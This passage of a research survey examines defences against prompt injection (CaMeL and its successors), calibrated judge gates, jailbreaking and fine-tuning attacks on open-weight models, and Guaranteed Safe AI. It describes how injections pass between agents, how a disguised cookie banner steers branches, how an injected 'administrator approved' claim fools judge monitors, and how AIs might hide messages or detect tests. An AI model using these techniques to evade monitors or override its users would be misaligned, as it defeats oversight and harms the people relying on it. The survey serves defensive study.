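Even if the reader returns whatever the attacker wants, the order to forward the bank's mail has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards mail and nothing in the email can add one. The attacker's account number reaches the last line, but the policy stops it there.

In general, the agent takes only actions that the planner wrote into the program and the policy allows. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a new branch. The attacker may know the whole design and make unlimited attempts, as in the seL4 theorems.

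Unlike seL4, CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter delivers this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found mistakes in the interpreter's tracking. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into text made the result trusted. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on the interpreter, as well as on the policies, the tags and the user's request. If an attacker persuades the user to paste hostile text into the request, the planner treats that text as instructions.

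Even a perfect interpreter does not prevent several kinds of harm. For example, if the user asks only how much the bill is and the email gives a false amount, the assistant repeats it. No policy applies because the assistant takes no action, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this case.

A policy can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a policy that checks only the account lets a deceived reader change a payment from £86 to £8,600, as long as the money goes to the real electricity company. Users or developers have to write these policies and keep them up to date.

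When a policy leaves the decision to the user, the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the request. Willison expects people who see many such requests to start approving them all, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jetlagged.

Finally, information can leak through what the agent does or doesn't do. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the balance is low, and then emails a stranger if the mark is still there. CaMeL tags the mark as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the mark never changes and still counts as public, so the email goes out and reveals the high balance. Garby and colleagues found this flaw. They also found that the loop that retries failed programs runs outside the tracking, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time. An attacker can't write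 such a program, but the planner might produce one by accident. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two working leaks, one of which used errors that an attacker triggers.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as much text, which raises running costs. The raw count included two successful attacks, but neither was a success within CaMeL's threat model. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews that happened to contain the words the benchmark's automatic check looks for. In the other, a document specified whom the agent should pay, which the threat model excludes.

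Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. In the table's second column, the two banking rows show the same agent with CaMeL's policies switched off, and the other two rows show an agent with no defence.

| Test | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 77% | None within the threat model |
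| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| AgentDojo banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 0% |

The banking figures come from Garby and colleagues, who built a competing system and ran only 16 different tasks, three times each. Their explanation is still plausible. Several of these tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, and a policy that blocks payments based on untrusted data also blocks paying a genuine bill.

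Their own agent lets the planner write exceptions into the program before the agent reads any untrusted data. It completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both replaced the contents of a bill with a false payment request. A rule based on where data came from cannot distinguish a false bill from a true one in the same file, so the agent can pay both, refuse both or ask the user.

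In the same experiments, planning in advance should have been enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, even without policies, because the attack needed a tool that a correct program for the task would never call. Two attacks of this kind still succeeded with the policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner had written a program that would carry out any instruction it found there.

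AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way, for example because a shop's checkout page requires it to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. CaMeL's perfect security on this benchmark means little, since an agent that never finishes a task gives an attacker few opportunities. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such replanning, and *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of those either.

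Most of these tests used fixed attacks, and the defences in the previous sections had also looked strong against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise injections after seeing which ones worked. On one target model, the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five target models. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, another system that enforces rules outside the model, and 2.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They used a small model and one hand-written attack, so their result is only weak evidence that such systems withstand adaptive attackers.

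### Attacks that leave the program intact

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when agents instruct each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent correctly treated the applicant database as untrusted, but put the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction, including an injection from the database, as its user's request, and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

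The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% average still matters because an attacker who knows about the flaw can aim for it.

In agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, the planner itself can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear, such as a line that closes any cookie banner. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site, an attack they call *branch steering*. The agent takes only steps that were in the program, and a policy to block the attack is hard to write because a click at some point on the screen has no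 fixed meaning. Their design kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models.

A later defence, COBRA, also limits which web requests each branch may send. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from existing benchmarks. These were also fixed attacks.

Other successors try to reduce the overhead or strengthen the checks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the entire program before it runs, so the planner can correct a forbidden step before the agent acts. Microsoft's FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) lets the planner choose one action at a time while hiding untrusted results from it. It stopped every injection in its benchmark only when its policies were on. *Flowsh* (2026) cites fides-gateway, a program Microsoft published on GitHub, but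 its publication doesn't show that any product relies on it.

### A check calibrated without an attacker

A program can check "pay at most £200 a day to any one recipient" by adding up payments, but checking "never email personal information to strangers" requires recognising personal information, which is usually done by another model that makes mistakes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calculates how well such a check holds under attack if the developer adjusted it when no attacker was present.

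A judge model scores each action the agent proposes, and a gate blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. The developer collects undisguised examples of forbidden actions and sets the threshold so that the judge rarely misses one. To keep the chance that an H-step episode is unsafe below d, the developer allows a miss rate of d/H at each step. This works because the chance that any step goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step.

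Then an attacker adds text to what the judge reads. If the attacker's budget, for example 16 added tokens (short pieces of text), can raise the miss rate by at most h at each step, the bound becomes:

> chance of an unsafe episode ≤ d + H · h

With d = 0.05 and H = 20, the developer allows a miss rate of 0.0025 per step. If h = 0.01, the rate rises to 0.0125 and the bound becomes 20 × 0.0125, or 0.25, which is five times as high. If every step is a forbidden action and the misses are independent, the actual chance is 1 − 0.9875²⁰, or about 22%, so the bound is fairly tight. With the same d and h, the bound reaches 1 at 95 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

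The bound needs several assumptions:

- Each action is either forbidden or permitted, and the gate can stop it before it takes effect.
- Apart from the disguise, forbidden actions in use come from the same population as the developer's examples.
- The attacker changes only what the judge reads, within the budget, and not the action itself.
- h is an upper limit for every disguise within the budget and for every threshold.

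The attacker may know the judge and the threshold and adapt from step to step. Like Singh's attacker who waits, this attacker appears only after the developer has finished testing. The bound is an average over episodes and over possible sets of examples, so a developer with an unlucky set may face a higher risk than the bound.

The upper limit on h is the hardest assumption to meet, because testing disguises gives only a lower limit. Ray tried adding a single 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action, and eight of 11 judges then missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the forbidden requests. Ray measured this at one fixed threshold, so the figures can't be used directly in the formula, but with h = 0.2 the bound would reach 1 within five steps.

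A developer who knows h can compensate by aiming for a miss rate of d/H − h. With h = 0.001, the target in the example falls from 0.0025 to 0.0015. With h = 0.01, the target would be negative, so no threshold can restore the original guarantee this way.

Low targets also require many examples. With n examples, the standard method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.25% requires at least 399 examples. Ray had 35 and used half at a time, which isn't enough for a 5% target even for a single step. At that target, the method set all 23 judges in the study to block everything. In a trial with a working agent, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

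### Exact rules compared with filters

A gate that can check the facts exactly doesn't need a calibration set or a limit on h. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule against every possible sequence of proposed actions if any violation shows up at a definite step and the gate can keep track of what it needs to detect that step. Examples include the daily payment limit and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The proof doesn't depend on what the model was told or whether it was deceived. The gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must allow or block the payment before the confirmation happens. CaMeLoT can check some rules of this kind because it examines the entire program in advance.

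A limit of £200 a day stays equally strict however many emails an attacker sends, whereas a filter has to recognise each attack, so an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Repeated attempts also help against a model trained to resist injections. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of one such model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

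The limit helps only against harms that somebody can define in advance, and strict rules also block legitimate work, as the banking and AgentDyn results show. An agent can therefore use exact rules for payments and a filter for the text it summarises. If the filter misses a false bill, the user may read a wrong amount, but the interpreter still won't pay an account that the user hasn't saved or approved.

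## Open-weight models: when the attacker holds the system

CaMeL works because its interpreter stands between the model and the tools. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an interpreter, filter or monitor, because these are separate programs. A person with the weights can also change the model itself by training it further.

### What the developer gives up

Anthropic could monitor how people used Claude Fable 5, block a reported jailbreak and eventually switch the model off. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot do any of this to copies that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the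 previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

An attacker with a copy of the model can try as many prompts as the hardware allows, with no provider to see the attempts or close an account. The attacker can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on text they choose and adjusting its parameters slightly at each step. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tool for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

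Retraining changes one of the eight slots, the system S. Suppose a developer has shown that a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The attacker will use a retrained copy, which is a different system that the guarantee doesn't cover. To cover retrained copies, the developer has to name a retraining budget in steps, tokens or dollars, say what data the attacker has, and claim that no copy made within that budget will give the dangerous help. The claim also has to hold for as long as copies exist. If the price of computation halved every year, retraining that costs $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in five years.

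### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its built-in refusals

A downloaded model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but an attacker may get past them by prompting alone. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every harmful request they made directly, but that with three jailbreaks they succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain they tried, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

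FAR.AI attributes these results to low-skill attackers. The attackers were its own researchers, so "low-skill" describes the attacks, which took 15 to 150 minutes of effort and required no advanced knowledge of machine learning. Somebody had posted the quickest attack on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. By contrast, FAR.AI's later search found no universal jailbreak for the two best-defended closed models below an estimated $14,000.

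Prompting is a weaker attack than retraining. The researchers used DeepSeek's official online service and did not alter the model. DeepSeek could still block these prompts on its own service, but not on copies that others run. Even if the refusals had withstood all three jailbreaks, that would not have shown how long they last under retraining.

Some open models refuse few requests even before an attacker modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them.

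### Training a model to resist retraining

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The method simulates retraining attacks while the developer is still training the model, and adjusts the model to make them less effective. They described it as the first method to remain robust under the red-teaming they considered.

Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack undid the protection. Casper and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that such tests are sensitive to the attacker's settings, and that a defence can withstand one form of tampering and fail against another. TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance*.

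The same thing has happened to other defences. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples, but when other teams attack, the strongest defence Casper and colleagues know of held for several hundred steps. A likely reason is that safety training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so a little retraining gets the model to use it again.

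*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search cut one model's score from 59% to 18%, leaving it too damaged to give an attacker much useful help.

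Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmful compliance under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR version's general score was 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

The team also tried a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, using data in which 2% of the examples were harmful. A tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered a Qwen model's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, all three models tested scored at least 0.82, whether defended by Booster or a variant of TAR. It would therefore be fair to say that Booster withstands 64 steps on data that is 2% harmful for that Qwen model, but false to say that it resists retraining.

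### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Another kind of guarantee is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, even after retraining. The developer can try to achieve this by removing the relevant documents from the training data, so an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of reviving what it learned in the original training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and about as well on everything else. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models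 with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

Those 305 million tokens are only 0.06% of what the models saw in their original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the lost knowledge as recovered at the end of that attack, and estimate that a single run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this many tokens isn't large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting the data to be harder than running the training. The documents and test questions they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

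For some models, attackers can easily get the data that was filtered out of training. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be more effective in much larger models. The researchers measured how well the models predict viral proteins, but not whether anyone could use them to do harm.

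The strongest new defence of 2026 combines filtering with training that makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. Token filtering removes single words or word parts instead of whole documents, and unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training.

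| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the attacker's work in the smallest model and increased it 20-fold in the largest, though it somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. But two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training text and takes very little computing time to process.

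Document filtering lasted for up to 305 million tokens in one study and 0.1 million in the other. The studies differ in model size, subject and test of recovery, which was answering questions in the first and predicting text in the second. Glarou and Jaggi also picked the attack settings that needed the fewest tokens for each model. A token budget therefore means little unless the developer also states how the testers measured recovery and how hard they searched for a quick attack.

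A related method trains the model to store the unwanted knowledge in a small group of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), undoing this took as many retraining steps as undoing strict filtering. The developer can keep the complete version for trusted users. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a similar split for closed models, with a filtered model for the public. They consider filtering the safer option as long as safeguards added after training remain weak.

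Filtering training data seems to work best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Filtering out knowledge of hacking would also make the model worse at defensive security work.

### Search tools and borrowed text

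A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But none of their defences held against retraining combined with supplied text.

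If a search engine finds the answer, the attacker could have found it too, so the model may add little. But experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the field might too. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A developer who guarantees that a model lacks certain knowledge should at least say whether the testers gave it a browser.

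New methods can also make a model more capable after release. Casper and colleagues point to gains from retraining on a few examples and from letting a model reason for longer. An attacker who has the weights can apply methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 20,000 times the $50 estimated for undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

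They trained versions that almost never refused, then tried to make them as good as possible at biology or hacking. They wanted to find out whether any version would reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below High, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the other three. Most of its improvement came from losing its refusals and from web browsing. In hacking, retraining made little difference. Neither the retrained model nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

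This comes closer to a complete guarantee than the other attempts because OpenAI named the attacker, the budget and the capability. But it is still a failed search, and a different attack might have got further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. That last gap may be small. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model, despite having seen only about half as much of some kinds of biological data, so the filter had probably removed little that mattered.

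OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers already had. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model with a published retraining test from before its release.

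### A few months behind the closed models

The best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Other estimates vary with the tests and models used. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The US agency CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind on a broader set of tests.

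The gap between open-weight and closed models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability from the public. If the average gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should match Claude Fable 5's June 2026 hacking ability by about the start of 2027. The average may not hold for every skill, but open models are already capable attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Fourteen months earlier, gpt-oss had failed every simulated network attack it attempted without hints.

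### The case for open release

Open models also make outside scrutiny much easier. Hossain and colleagues had the parameters, so they could test 21 models and show that the published defences failed. No outsider could do the same for Fable 5, and the dispute over its jailbreak depended partly on a comparison that Anthropic ran. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a system close to the best of its time, and that open models spread power more widely.

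Users can adapt an open model to their needs and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. This can help defenders. A hospital can use one to examine its own software without sending the code to another company, and no classifier will block the work as a possible attack. A browser maker could find out which fixes are most urgent by using the method Epoch AI tested.

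The added risk may also be small when attackers can already download a comparable model, as they could when OpenAI released gpt-oss. It may be larger for the first open model to reach a new level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

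Since nobody can recall a released model, the developer can act on a bad test result only before publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, for example by offering the model online first and letting outsiders retrain it on the developer's computers. If someone finds a dangerous capability then, the developer can still withdraw the model.

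## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to prove safety in the world

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to let an AI's output take effect only with a mathematical proof that the output is safe, or that its risk is below a stated limit. The requirement would apply no matter who trained the AI or how. One place to check the proof would be a company that makes DNA to order, which can turn down a sequence designed by an open-weight model even if someone has downloaded the model and trained away its refusals.

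In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called building such systems the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. They argued that even an AI that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a general framework.

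### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the AI, or a single output, against the specification. It produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation, and both hold only relative to the world model.

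One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a screen for DNA orders. A DNA synthesiser builds whatever sequence a customer sends, which could be part of a dangerous virus. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the risk of harmful use to stay below a cautious limit. The company would make the DNA only if the verifier confirmed that the order met this specification. This theorem would be about what happens to people, whereas the theorems about seL4 cover only what happens inside the computer.

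Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
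| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Developers can mix levels, for example by modelling a sensor exactly and the people around it only loosely. But a strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8, where testers who stop early can calculate how much they have left unchecked. Most of the language model tests described in earlier sections would be at levels 1 to 4.

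### Why its authors think testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Even a good test record can go out of date. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about models that can tell when they are being tested.

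Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI take civil engineering as their model for a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory later helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The example supports the use of theory more strongly than it supports the use of proof. Bridge engineers calculate tolerances but still rely on measured failure rates, and no adversary keeps altering the river to find a bridge's weakest part.

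### How much biology a DNA screen would need

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Dickson compares them to the case of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software but had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

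Dickson thinks a precise prediction for DNA would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such a screen would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

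Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it never classifies something dangerous as safe, a property called *sound overapproximation*. For example, to prove that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This requires modeling a tiny patch of cell membrane, without predicting patient behavior such as coughing. Ammann accepts that the full plan is still too hard, and that requiring such a proof would also block some helpful gene therapies.

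The two sides are partly arguing about different specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes synthesisers that provably cannot make particular pathogens, and also a screen for harmful sequences in general.

| The screen refuses | What somebody has to model | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence on a fixed list | The synthesiser's software and hardware | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
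| Any virus that might enter human cells | How proteins interact at the cell surface | Harm by other routes, such as toxins |
| Anything that could harm people | The human body and whatever customers might do with the DNA | Nothing, if the model is right |

A proof for the fixed list is mostly a proof about software, which engineers can already write. It would be worth having, but an attacker would then look for something that isn't on the list. Dickson is right that the last row is far beyond current science. The middle row is still in dispute, and the answer depends on whether biologists can model unfamiliar proteins well enough to be sure that the model never underestimates the danger.

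### An attacker who searches for the model's mistakes

The framework allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 DNA orders and 37% over 10,000.

This calculation needs an upper limit on the error rate, but a limit measured on ordinary orders can be useless against an attacker. Someone with a copy of the screen could try designs until the model got one wrong, much as the Go adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged. A sound overapproximation would prevent this, but the model would have to be sound for every sequence an attacker could invent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well until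 a capable AI starts optimising for it, so stronger AIs need more accurate specifications.

Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. This suits a power grid, where operators constantly measure voltages and flows. It would help much less with a DNA screen, because the first sign of a wrong prediction might be an outbreak.

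The physical machine is another weak point. Dickson asks how anyone could know that the actual synthesiser matches the one described in the proof, with no altered wiring or hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the guarantee then depends on these working too, and the attacker may be someone with physical access to the machine.

### Persuasion and other harms that are hard to define

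Whether a chatbot's answer misleads someone depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can deceive people when shown out of context. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

Ammann largely concedes this. She considers natural language too open for a formal definition of safety and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. Instead, she would contain a powerful AI and restrict what it can send out. If the verifier also requires a proof that an answer is the *only* correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline. That choice lets it pass on at most one bit of information, which would stop it from hiding messages in its answers.

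Few useful texts are the only correct answer to a question, though, so the restriction suits a mathematical problem better than a letter or a medical explanation. Ammann thinks the best uses are in fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

### What ARIA's programme has delivered by 2026

The largest test of the idea in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified *gatekeeper*.

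ARIA has since changed that plan substantially. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, the programme's leaders said they would probably have chosen none of the applicants for the machine-learning phase, because ordinary AI models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

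Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, states that the hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available has been falsified. A gatekeeper protects people only from AIs whose users go through it, and the owner of an open-weight model can bypass it. A check at the DNA company would still work unless the customer had a DNA synthesiser.

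By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which announced the call, explains that teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep raising their targets as AI improves. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of that supply. The programme page lists no system in use with a proved limit on physical harm, although the programme runs until the end of 2027.

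Ammann's best precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attack on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can keep hackers out of a physical machine, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter won't crash.

AI has already greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, as the 123 verified libraries show. Dalrymple and colleagues expected this. They also hoped to spread the work across many AIs, since a finished world model and specification could be reused, while testers have to start again with each AI.

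But making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with the verifier. Ammann expects the remaining need for trust to lie mostly in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. AI can help draft a world model, but somebody has to check whether it is true, which took 80 interviews for the medicine supply chain and takes laboratory work for unfamiliar proteins.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

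Some critics think a safety guarantee for advanced AI is impossible in principle, however good the world model. They often cite Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

A perfect safety checker cannot exist, because it could be used to tell which programs finish. Take any harmless program Q, and write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, deletes all the user's files. The new program is safe only if Q runs forever, so checking whether it is safe would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

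*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no one can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AI that can run arbitrary programs. That is correct for a single procedure that must handle all such AIs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular AI. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that the theorem leaves room for proofs about specific programs, for restricted programming languages and for verifiers that sometimes fail to reach an answer.

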